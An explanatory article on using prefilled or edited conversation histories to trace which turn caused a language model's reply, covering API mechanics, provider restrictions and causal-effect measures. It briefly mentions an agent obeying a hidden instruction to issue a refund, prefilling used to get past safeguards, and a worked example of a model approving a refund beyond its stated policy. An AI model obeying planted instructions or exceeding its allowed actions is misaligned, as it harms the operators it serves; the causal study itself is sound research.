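# Prefilled conversation histories as a causal tool for studying the behaviour of language models

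## Conversation histories as something an experimenter can set

A prefilled conversation history is a conversation that an experimenter writes, wholly or in part, and gives to a chat model as if it had already happened. The model then writes the next reply. Researchers change one message, keep the rest the same, and compare the replies to try to find out which part of the conversation led the model to answer as it did. The method needs only the ordinary interface through which software developers send text to the model, so researchers can use it on commercial systems as well as on models they run themselves.

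A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model (a program that continues text) that its developer has trained further to write the next message in a conversation. The software sends the model the whole conversation each time it writes a message, which is why it seems to remember what it wrote earlier.

### What the model receives

That copy is a list of messages, each with a role. System messages carry the operator's instructions, user messages carry what the person typed, and assistant messages carry the model's earlier replies. Tool messages hold the results when the model looks something up or runs a program. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also calls each request "independent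 and stateless". Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but the model still processes the full history. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input at every turn.

The server joins the messages into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the server draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until it draws the marker that ends the turn. If *h* is the history and the reply consists of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, then

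P(reply | *h*) = P(*r*₁ | *h*) × P(*r*₂ | *h*, *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *h*, *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

Everything that happened earlier in the conversation can affect the reply only through *h*. An experimenter who controls *h* controls all of it.

The formula gives a distribution, and a recorded reply is one draw from it, so two identical requests can get different answers. Developers used to reduce this variation by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the server always take the most likely token. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that hosted models still vary from run to run at this setting, because rounding errors depend on how the server batches requests. The option is also disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, recent Claude models return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default.

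An ordinary assistant message does not record who wrote it. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, while OpenAI describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". Experimenters exploit that presumption, though models sometimes detect that they did not generate a message.

### A kettle bought 45 days ago

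Suppose a shop uses a chat model for customer service, with a system prompt that allows returns within 30 days. A customer writes, "I bought a kettle 45 days ago, can I return it?" The model wrongly answers, "Returns are accepted within 60 days." The customer writes, "Great, it is unopened," and the model replies, "Unopened items get a full refund." The customer then asks, "So will you refund me?" and the model approves the refund.

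Several parts of the conversation could explain the model's answer. The false 60-day deadline is the most obvious, but the promise of a full refund came later and bears more directly on the question. The customer's remark that the kettle is unopened may have mattered, or the confident wording of the last question. The earlier turns may also have had little effect, if this model approves most refunds whatever its instructions.

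The last message alone is no help, since it mentions neither the kettle nor the 45 days. Real conversations often end with a message that leaves out earlier details. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched for explicit details such as budgets, locations and corrections in the user messages of 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection of people's exchanges with language models. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind of detail appeared earlier but not in the final message. Among conversations with five or more user turns, the shares were 72.2% and 71.0%. Tannenbaum did not rerun any of the conversations, so these figures measure how often the history contains details the final message lacks, not how often the history changes the answer.

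Reading the whole transcript doesn't answer the question either. A model that approves nearly any refund a polite customer asks for could have produced the kettle conversation word for word, and so could a model that approves this refund only because an earlier message gives the deadline as 60 days. The two models differ in what they would have done if the conversation had gone differently, which a transcript doesn't show.

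In an example from Shah, a customer-support agent (a model that acts in steps, using tools) receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool, and sends the customer a friendly confirmation. The tool call only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so it is wrong to blame the call, even though that is the natural reading.

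Developers often give this job to a second language model, which reads the transcript and names the step at fault. Shah calls this "correlational pattern-matching" and reports that the best such judge picked the right step about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. That figure is from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to how a current one would score. A better judge would still have to guess between the two refund models above. It might guess well from knowing how models tend to behave, but checking the guess requires changing the conversation and running the model again.

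### Three things called prefilling

An experimenter can make such a change in several places, and people use "prefilling" for all of them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried three of these places on similar questions. They asked models for simple preferences, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then supplied text that argued for one side or the other.

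An experimenter can start the model's current reply by ending the history with an unfinished assistant message, which the model then continues. Anthropic uses the word "prefill" only for this technique. In an example from its guide, the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the reply is started with "The answer is (", and the model returns the single letter C. Wang and colleagues supplied about the first 25 words of an answer, cutting it off mid-sentence. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 finished a passage praising blockbusters and then said it would lean toward indie games, its usual choice. In the kettle example, starting the reply with "Yes, I have approved" would be nearly useless because it supplies the outcome under study. A neutral opening such as "Decision:" can be useful because it makes the replies easier to score.

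**Supplying complete earlier turns.** The experimenter writes a complete earlier assistant message and places a user message after it. Wang and colleagues wrote a reply that chose blockbusters, followed it with a fixed request for one final answer, and recorded the model's choice. In the kettle conversation, an experimenter might change 60 days to 30 in the first assistant message. The model still writes its whole next reply, so this form is well suited to studying the effect of an earlier turn.

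**Supplying reasoning.** Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, usually hidden from the user. An experimenter can write the first part of this reasoning and let the model continue. Wang and colleagues did this with models that supported it. With closed models that did not, they opened an imitation reasoning block inside the visible reply. This is a started reply formatted as reasoning, so results from it may not carry over to the model's actual reasoning.

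Prefilling also serves attackers, who use it to get past models' safeguards.

An experimenter can use a supplied history in two ways. One is to keep the history the same in every run and vary something else. For example, a tester might give the kettle conversation to four models and compare how often each approves the refund. The other is to vary the history itself. The tester runs one model many times on the original conversation and many times on a copy with the 60 changed to 30, then compares the two approval rates. Only this second design gives evidence about which turn caused the approval.

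If the edited copy produces far fewer refunds, concluding that the 60-day message caused the approval still requires some assumptions. The drop has to be larger than the model's own randomness would produce. The edit has to have changed only the deadline, which is difficult because the customer's "Great" makes little sense after a message that rules the return out. The model has to treat the edited conversation as it would a natural one, and treat messages it never wrote as its own. The experimenter also has to choose whether to keep the later messages as recorded or generate new ones after the edit, because the two approaches measure different effects.

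### What outsiders can edit

An experimenter can use an edited history only if the provider accepts it. As of December 2026, outsiders can still write complete past assistant turns for the main commercial models. Anthropic's example sends Claude Opus 5.5 a greeting, a handwritten assistant reply of "Hello!" and a further question, which the model answers. The other two kinds of prefilling have become much harder.

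In 2025 Anthropic recommended that developers write the start of Claude's reply themselves, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a "powerful technique". Now only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a started reply. Later models return an error, which Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives as "The conversation must end with a user message." Anthropic is also retiring the older models. It has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, and its *Create a Message* gives January 22, 2027 as the end date for Claude Opus 4.5. Experimenters who need started replies can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or other hosted models. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported their kind of tampering through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

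Providers restrict access to reasoning more tightly. Anthropic returns a Claude model's full reasoning only in encrypted form, with at most a readable summary, and checks a signature when the developer sends the reasoning back. Outsiders therefore cannot write or alter Claude's reasoning. OpenAI also returns reasoning only in encrypted form.

The newest restriction also covers edits to the visible messages. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were altering earlier turns to extract Claude's reasoning and train other models on it without permission, a practice known as illicit distillation. Requests to Anthropic's newer models now fail if anything before a block of reasoning has changed, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped.

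| Claude models | Started reply | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default | Editing a message that comes before recorded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and earlier | Accepted | Dropped, except by Opus 4.5 | No check |
| 4.6 to 5 | Error | Kept | No check |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Error | Kept | Error or dropped reasoning, for accounts created since August 31, 2026 |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Error | Kept | Error or dropped reasoning, for all accounts |

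OpenAI has a similar rule. From GPT-6.2 on, if a developer inserts or edits anything before a piece of reasoning, the service removes that reasoning but still answers, and it notes the removal in the response. Deleting a whole message does not by itself trigger the removal.

These rules can spoil a comparison without anyone noticing. Suppose the kettle conversation is a real recording, with hidden reasoning before each assistant message, and an experimenter changes 60 days to 30 in the first assistant message. The provider drops the reasoning behind the second assistant message because it comes after the edit. The reasoning behind the first comes before the edit, so it stays, and it may well mention 60 days, contradicting the edited message. In the unedited run, all the reasoning is present and matches the messages. A difference in refunds between the two runs could therefore come from the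 new deadline, the missing reasoning or the contradiction.

The simplest remedy is to remove earlier reasoning from both versions. Anthropic permits this outside tool use, and OpenAI has a setting on supported models that excludes reasoning from earlier turns from the model's context. However, neither version then exactly matches the history the model had in context when it approved the refund.

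## What it means to say an earlier turn caused a reply

Suppose that correcting the deadline in the kettle conversation stops most of the refunds. The argument that the false deadline caused the approval has four premises:

1. The model's replies to the original history and to the edited history differ by more than chance.
2. The edit changed only the feature in question, here the deadline.
3. The model handles the edited history as it would handle one that arose naturally.
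4. The model treats assistant turns that someone supplied as it treats its own.

Therefore that feature of that turn caused the reply, in conversations like this one.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support the narrow causal claim that changing the deadline in this text changes what the model writes next. Extending that claim to ordinary use also requires premises 3 and 4. If the model detects the edit and becomes more careful with money as a result, the edit has still caused the drop in refunds, but the drop is poor evidence of what a false deadline does in ordinary use.

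Philosophers of causation have worked on premise 2 for decades, and they call a change that meets it an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for one. The intervention must be the only thing that sets the supposed cause, and any effect it has on the outcome must go through that cause. It must not depend on anything that affects the outcome by another route, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

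A tester who types the text of a message automatically meets the condition about being the only cause, but the other conditions can fail. In the encyclopedia's example, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because receiving treatment encourages them, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery without causing it. The customer's "Great", which no longer fits after the kettle edit, could mislead a tester in the same way. If the model refuses because of that mismatch, the tester could wrongly attribute the refusal to the deadline.

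The words "in conversations like this one" are also needed because a false deadline might change the answer for a customer who is 15 days late but not for one who is a year late.

### Two questions about one refund

The shop's developer might ask how often the model would approve refunds if the deadline message were changed. A manager might ask whether the model would have refused the refund the shop actually paid if the message in that same run had given 30 days. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) treats the developer's question, which is about the effects of a cause, as a separate problem from the manager's, which is about the cause of an effect.

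Their example is a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. Pfizer won. The court would consider the general claim only for a dose of 80 mg, and it found the individual claim unproven in the two test cases.

The tester can answer the developer's question with an experiment, by running both versions many times and comparing the approval rates. The manager's question is harder. Everyone knows that the message gave 60 days and that the model approved the refund, but not whether the message caused the approval. Dawid and Musio argue that data alone can often only narrow the answer to a range.

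Suppose the model approves the refund in 90% of runs with the original history and 20% with the edited one. Out of 100 original runs, 90 end in a refund, and 20 would have done so with the edited history. If those 20 are all among the 90, the other 70 refunds depended on the false deadline, which is 78% of them. If ten of the 20 are instead runs that ended in refusal, 80 of the 90 refunds depended on it, or 89%. More runs would not narrow this range, because the tester never sees the same run both with and without the edit.

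Language models offer a partial way round this, because software can record the random numbers it uses to draw tokens and reuse them after an edit. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple". With new random numbers, the model might go on to thank the user for asking. With the recorded ones, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the original sentence. Setting the same random seed is not enough, because the model now starts writing at a different point and the numbers are applied to the wrong tokens.

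Even when the random numbers are recorded, the answer depends on the choice of sampler. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two samplers can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about what a particular run would have produced. Both research groups use the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. It keeps the original token unless the edit has raised some other token's probability by a larger factor. If a single token settles whether the model approves the refund, this method gives the manager 78%, while another sampler with the same approval rates could give 89%.

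The choice of sampler can greatly affect how often the two draws match. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared samplers on artificial pairs of distributions that differed in 18% of their probability. The best possible method drew the same token from both distributions 82% of the time. A simpler method that reuses one random number did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on vocabulary size and how concentrated the probabilities were.

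### Total, direct and mediated effects

An early turn can affect the outcome by two paths. The model reads that turn when it writes the final reply, and it also reads the turns in between, which might have come out differently. Let *a* be the content of the early turn, *L* the turns between it and the outcome, and *u* the random numbers behind those turns. *L*(*a*, *u*) is what the later turns become, given *a* and *u*, and *Y*(*a*, *L*) is the score of the outcome. A subscript 0 marks what the recording contains, and a prime marks a new value. Mahale's four quantities are then:

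Total effect under fresh randomness = E[*Y*(*a*′, *L*(*a*′, *u*′))] − *y*₀

Total effect under recorded randomness = E[*Y*(*a*′, *L*(*a*′, *u*₀))] − *y*₀

Direct effect = E[*Y*(*a*′, *L*₀)] − *y*₀

Mediated remainder = total effect under recorded randomness − direct effect

E stands for the average over the new values. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter pins the later turns, keeping them exactly as recorded. In a chat the outcome is usually the last reply, so the model writes that reply again each time, and the experimenter pins only the turns in between.

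*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes two ways of pinning. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only alongside aspirin. If the experimenter keeps the aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the drug has no effect. Pearl calls the effect measured this way the natural direct effect. If the experimenter instead gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug has an effect, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. Mahale's direct effect is the natural kind, since it keeps the later turns at the values they took without the change. Robins and Greenland had already defined this kind in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

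The natural direct effect is the easiest of the four effects to estimate in a chat, because the log already contains the unedited later turns. In medicine it is hard to measure, because it requires knowing what each treated patient would have done untreated. However, the later turns that are kept fixed in the chat may be ones the model would seldom write after the edit.

Chatzi and colleagues measured both a total and a direct effect in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They asked it to invent people for a census, listing each person's attributes in a fixed order with sex near the start and income near the end. They then switched each person's sex and reused the recorded random numbers. For the total effect, the model rewrote everything after sex. For the direct effect, it kept the recorded attributes up to income. In both cases, most incomes stayed the same or moved in the direction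 of a pay gap, and the total effect varied more from person to person. The men and women in the original list had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed this pattern.

The total effect is harder to measure when the model was talking to a person. The kettle customer would have to respond to the corrected deadline, and is no longer there to do so. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead resend the recorded user messages and let the model rewrite its own later replies, which measures something between a total and a direct effect. They tested 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when given a task piece by piece than when given it all at once. In each run they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged". At least one such replacement raised the final score in 151 of the conversations, and more than one did in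 100 of those. Some of the gains might have appeared if the conversations had been rerun without an edit, but the result is a reason not to assume that a single turn caused a failure.

The mediated remainder can also mislead, because it can be 0 even when the reply depends on the intermediate turn. Suppose a model approves the refund only if the history contains both the false deadline and the promise of a full refund, and makes the promise only after the false deadline. If we correct the deadline and let the model continue, it no longer approves the refund, so the total effect is −1. If we correct the deadline but hold the promise fixed, the model still doesn't approve the refund, so the direct effect is also −1 and the remainder is 0. Yet removing the promise alone would also have stopped the refund.

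Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this by separately measuring the part of the effect that passes through later decisions. They keep the original action but change the later decisions to those that would have followed the new one. In their simulation of a patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI assistant, overriding one of the assistant's recommendations would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. They attribute 46% of that effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

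### Mahale's chain, worked by hand

Mahale uses an artificial agent to show how far these quantities can come apart. The agent takes four steps, and each produces a 0 or a 1. It begins with an idle coin flip that nothing later depends on. Then comes a retrieval, also a fair coin flip, which stands for looking something up. Another idle flip follows. Finally the agent makes a tool call, which copies the retrieval's value with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. The outcome is

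*y* = *w* × retrieval + (1 − *w*) × tool call, with *w* = 0.5.

The retrieval is the decisive step because it affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the outcome is 1. The random number for the tool call was 0.770, which is below 0.9, so the tool call copied the retrieval's value.

If the experimenter redraws the opening idle flip and reruns everything after it with fresh randomness, the retrieval becomes a new coin flip and averages 0.5. The tool call and the outcome then also average 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same effect. The idle flip gets this score only because the rerun also redraws the retrieval. Mahale proves that the two steps tie on every run of the chain, whatever the recorded values, so no cut-off on effect size can separate them.

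The second idle flip and the tool call also have equal effects. After either is redrawn, the retrieval is still 1, but the new tool call may reverse it. The outcome averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, an effect of −0.05.

Under recorded randomness, only the step being tested gets a new draw. Redrawing the opening idle flip now changes nothing, because the retrieval reuses its recorded number and comes out as 1 again. When the experimenter redraws the retrieval, it is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the tool call copies it because the tool call's number is still 0.770. The outcome is 1 or 0, averaging 0.5, so the retrieval's effect is still −0.50. To find the direct part of this effect, the experimenter holds the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5 and averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 passes through the tool call.

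| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, recorded randomness | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening idle flip | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle flip | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Half of the retrieval's redraws match its recorded value, which makes the scores smaller. Forcing the retrieval from 1 to 0 would lower the outcome by 1.00, of which 0.50 is a direct effect.

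### Zeros that do not mean "no influence"

Recorded randomness gives both idle steps a score of exactly 0, as it should, but it also gives the retrieval a score of exactly 0 on about one run in ten. On those runs, the random number for the tool call is 0.9 or higher, so the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. If the retrieval is *r*, the outcome is 0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*), which equals 0.5 whether *r* is 0 or 1, so redrawing the retrieval cannot change the outcome.

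The retrieval still affects the outcome on those runs. For example, if the retrieval came out as 1 and the tool call as 0, holding the tool call at 0 and redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.25, compared with the recorded 0.5. The direct effect is therefore −0.25, and the path through the tool call cancels it by contributing +0.25. More reruns would not reveal the direct effect, because the cancellation is exact. The total effect under fresh randomness is also 0 in this example.

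The paths cancel exactly only when *w* = 0.5, but opposing paths are a problem at other weights too. With *w* = 0.4, the same run gives a direct effect of −0.20, a mediated remainder of +0.30 and a total of +0.10, so the share of the effect that passed through later steps is 300%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by that share and now excludes cases where the paths oppose each other. Such cases may be common in practice. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also cause a later checking step to raise a flag.

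The zero also depends on reusing the tool call's random number after its input has changed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead keeps a recorded value as long as its inputs match the recording, and draws a new one when they don't. Applied with equal weights to the run where the retrieval was 1 and the tool call 0, this rule gives the retrieval −0.225 instead of 0, and the idle steps still score 0. This advantage would mostly disappear in a chat, because each turn takes the whole earlier conversation as its input. After any edit, the inputs of all later turns no longer match the recording, so the model redraws those turns and the problem with fresh randomness returns.

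A simpler problem with resampling is that it can't measure the effect of a step that comes out the same every time. If *q* = 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing it always returns the recorded value. All its measured effects are then 0, although half the outcome depends on it. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting, next to every effect, how often the redraw changed the step. Similarly, if a model writes "60 days" every time it reaches that point in the kettle conversation, resampling the message will never reveal the deadline's effect, so the tester has to write in a different deadline.

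### Where the outcome became fixed

Causal Agent Replay, the tool that Shah built for tracing agents' failures, offers both kinds of change. It has five interventions:

- have the model redraw a step;
- force the step to a chosen action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the history the model reads at that point;
- hand the rest of the run to a different model.

Changing 60 to 30 counts as forcing an action if the tester starts from the deadline message, but as editing the history if the tester starts from the final reply.

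Shah relies mainly on redrawing, which has the advantage that nobody has to invent text. Redrawing a step and rerunning the rest is informative only when the tester starts from a particular run with a known outcome, such as a refund that should not have happened, and asks how often a redraw avoids that outcome. Averaged over every run an agent might produce, redrawing has no effect, because the new draws come from the same probabilities as the old ones.

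Shah lets the later steps run with fresh randomness and recognises that irrelevant early steps then appear to have an effect too. The tool therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which computes a confidence interval for each step's effect and selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. This is the last point where deciding again could still have rescued the run. On an artificial three-step agent, the rule selected the decisive middle step.

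Mahale ran both methods on 60 runs of the chain. The commitment rule selected the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect under recorded randomness in 52 of the runs. When the tool call has copied the retrieval, the retrieval has an effect of size 0.50 and the tool call only 0.05. The commitment rule still selects the tool call because it is the last step with a nonzero effect. When the tool call has reversed the retrieval, the retrieval has no effect and the tool call has an effect of size 0.45, so both methods select the tool call.

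Mahale treats both results as valid even though they disagree. The commitment rule identifies the step where the outcome became fixed, while the recorded-randomness effect identifies the step whose own action made the difference. Someone placing a last check before money leaves the account needs the first measure, and someone tracing which part of the system supplied the deciding information needs the second.

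The commitment rule has a weakness too, because its result can depend on the number of reruns. On an ordinary run of the chain, redrawing the tool call produces a different call only one time in ten. With 20 reruns, there is a 12% chance that the tester sees no change and so has no grounds for selecting the tool call.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser criterion. A language model that has seen the failure proposes several corrected versions of a step, and the agent reruns the later steps after each one. The step counts as responsible if at least one version turns failure into success. This is a sensible way to look for repairs, but it assigns causes poorly because a rerun can succeed by chance. If reruns succeeded 10% of the time whatever the tested step contained, an irrelevant step given five attempts would count as responsible 41% of the time.

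### Turns that matter only together

All these methods change one step at a time, so they give misleading results when two steps jointly cause a failure. Shah considers an agent that fails only if two steps both go wrong. If the tester corrects either step and leaves the other wrong, the failure disappears, so each step seems fully responsible and the credit adds up to 2. If the tester instead redraws the step that isn't being tested, it usually comes out right, so neither step seems to matter much.

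Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of failure when the agent keeps the recorded actions for the steps in *S* and redraws the rest. Put the *n* steps in some order and restore their recorded actions one at a time. Each restoration changes the probability of failure, and a step's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all *n*! possible orders:

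*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over the orders and *S* is the set of steps restored before *i*.

In Shah's test case, two steps matter jointly and a third does not matter. His exact total of 0.91 implies that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the probability of failure with both redrawn is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Restoring one bad action raises it to 0.30, and restoring the other raises it to 1. A step therefore adds 0.21 if it is restored first and 0.70 if it is restored second, an average of 0.455. The two averages add up to 0.91, the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909. Single-step redrawing overcounts, giving 1.61, because redrawing the earlier of the two steps also redraws the later one. Redrawing the earlier step lowers the failure rate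 by 0.91, and redrawing the later one lowers it by 0.70.

This method takes a lot of computing time because the number of subsets doubles with every extra step. Shah samples random orders instead of trying them all, so the values have some sampling error.

Shapley values also depend on what replaces a step. Li, Lee and Bareinboim computed them for a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in 13 moves. When the replacement moves were random, the moves received almost equal credit, because nearly every one had to be right. When the replacements came from a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the moves after the door received almost no credit, because the navigator would have made them anyway. The false deadline's credit in the kettle conversation will likewise depend on whether the tester replaces it with the correct deadline,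 an empty acknowledgement or another draw from the model.

### Back to the kettle

The approval rates used earlier were 90% with the original history and 20% after correcting the deadline. Suppose the model rewrote its second message in both cases, while the customer's messages stayed as recorded. If correcting the deadline lowers approvals only from 90% to 70% when the tester holds the promise of a full refund fixed, then 20 of the 70 percentage points are a direct effect of the correction and 50 come through the promise. Preventing the false deadline would therefore stop most of these refunds, but correcting it after the model has made the promise would stop few.

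The manager wants to know whether the one refund the shop paid depended on the false deadline, but still has only a range: between 78% and 89% of such refunds did. A more exact answer for this refund would require the recorded random numbers and a choice of sampler.

Asking which turn fixed the refund can lead to a different turn. The model still refuses one time in ten from the recorded history, so with enough reruns the commitment rule selects the final approval. If the model instead approved every time from that history, and always promised a full refund after the 60-day message, redrawing the approval or the promise would never change the outcome. The rule would then select the message with the false deadline, provided the model sometimes gives the correct deadline at that point. If it writes "60 days" every time, redrawing the assistant's messages will not reveal a cause, and the tester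 has to edit the deadline by hand.

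## Separating the effect of an edit from the effect of running the model again

A log holds one outcome for each conversation, and the model might have produced a different one from the same history. When a tester edits a turn, runs the model again and gets a new outcome, the edit may not have caused the change. To test premise 1, the tester also has to rerun the conversation without the edit.

Suppose the tester neutralises the first assistant message in the kettle conversation by replacing it with an empty acknowledgement such as "Acknowledged". This removes the false 60-day deadline but keeps the turn. The tester resends the customer's recorded messages and lets the model rewrite its second message and its final answer. In 20 such runs, the model approves the refund 6 times, a rate of 0.30. (These numbers are invented and differ from the approval rates used earlier.) The recorded run ended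 in approval, which counts as 1, so the edit seems to have an effect of 0.30 − 1 = −0.70.

The tester then does the same without the edit, keeping the first assistant message as recorded and letting the model rewrite the other two. This control is an unedited replay, and some papers call it a placebo. The model approves the refund in 14 of 20 runs, so it refuses 30% of the time even when nobody has changed anything. The apparent effect has two parts:

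apparent effect = effect of the edit + effect of running the model again

−0.70 = (0.30 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 1)

The edit accounts for only −0.40. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.145, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.68 to −0.12. Premise 1 therefore holds, but the tester has learned little about the size of the effect. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.10 would take around 160 runs of each version.

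The unedited replay has to start from the same point as the edited one. If the tester kept the recorded promise of a full refund in the unedited replay and regenerated only the final answer, the model might approve the refund 19 times out of 20. The difference in approval rate would then be −0.65, but part of it would come from regenerating the promise in the edited replay rather than from the edit.

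An unedited replay also corrects the score of the idle opening flip in Mahale's chain, which was −0.50 under fresh randomness. When everything after the flip is rerun, the outcome averages 0.5 whether the experimenter keeps the recorded flip or redraws it, so the flip's effect is 0. With the same control, the effect of the retrieval is −0.45, that of the second idle flip is 0 and that of the tool call is −0.05. This control needs no recorded random numbers, but it measures how often something happens, which is what the developer wants to know, and adds no information about the single refund that worries the manager.

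### Why temperature 0 does not remove the problem

If a model always chose the most likely token, an unedited replay would reproduce the recording exactly, so researchers wouldn't need to run one. Setting the temperature to 0 is meant to make the model choose this way, but the outputs of hosted models still vary.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions to score each possible next token. The provider's server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and its low-level routines add the numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch.

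According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size are the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0. Repeating one calculation on the same data gives identical results, but the batch size changes with the load on the server, and this can change the order in which numbers are added and so how the result is rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that follows from a different word. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were the same.

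*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt such routines, but a tester who uses a commercial service has to accept whatever the provider runs. Exact repetition is easier for testers who run a model themselves. Shah found that a local model reproduced its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) uses requests sent one at a time to examine another source of variation that may affect edited histories. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them when the same text arrives again, which can give a slightly different result from calculating everything afresh. An edited history matches the stored text only up to the edit, whereas an unedited replay may match much more of it. The server may therefore process the two differently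 for reasons unrelated to the edit's content.

These small differences grow over a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models tasks such as working out the profit on a house sale. Sometimes the model received the whole task in one message, and sometimes a simulated user revealed the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value one message at a time. They ran each task repeatedly and measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. When GPT-4o received the whole task at once, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 to 2.8. When the details arrived over several messages, the gap was 29.7 even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. One different token in an early reply can change what the user writes next, and the runs diverge further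 from there.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a similar problem in long reasoning, where rounding differences in the early tokens can change a reasoning model's chain of thought and answer.

Even if a model replayed exactly, comparing one run of each version would not be enough. Any edit changes the numbers that the model calculates, so an edit with no relevant content could still change the outcome when two options were nearly tied. Replaying the unedited history would not reveal this, because it would always match the recording. The tester would have to compare the edit with several harmless rewordings of the same turn.

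### What happens when testers pick failed runs

People usually investigate failed runs, and some of those runs failed by bad luck. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which 50 are too hard for it and 50 are ones it completes 80% of the time. On average it fails 60 tasks, 10 of them through bad luck. If a tester reruns those 60 with an edit that has no effect, about 8 will succeed, so compared with the recorded outcomes the edit seems to have repaired 13% of the failures. The same effect, called regression to the mean, makes the edit seem harmful when the tester applies it to the 40 successes, because about 8 of them will fail.

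In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem in multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on a task together. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three such systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0. When they restarted a task from scratch, the system failed in the same way only 67.97% of the time. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the point of failure and let the system continue, the figure rose to 80.78%.

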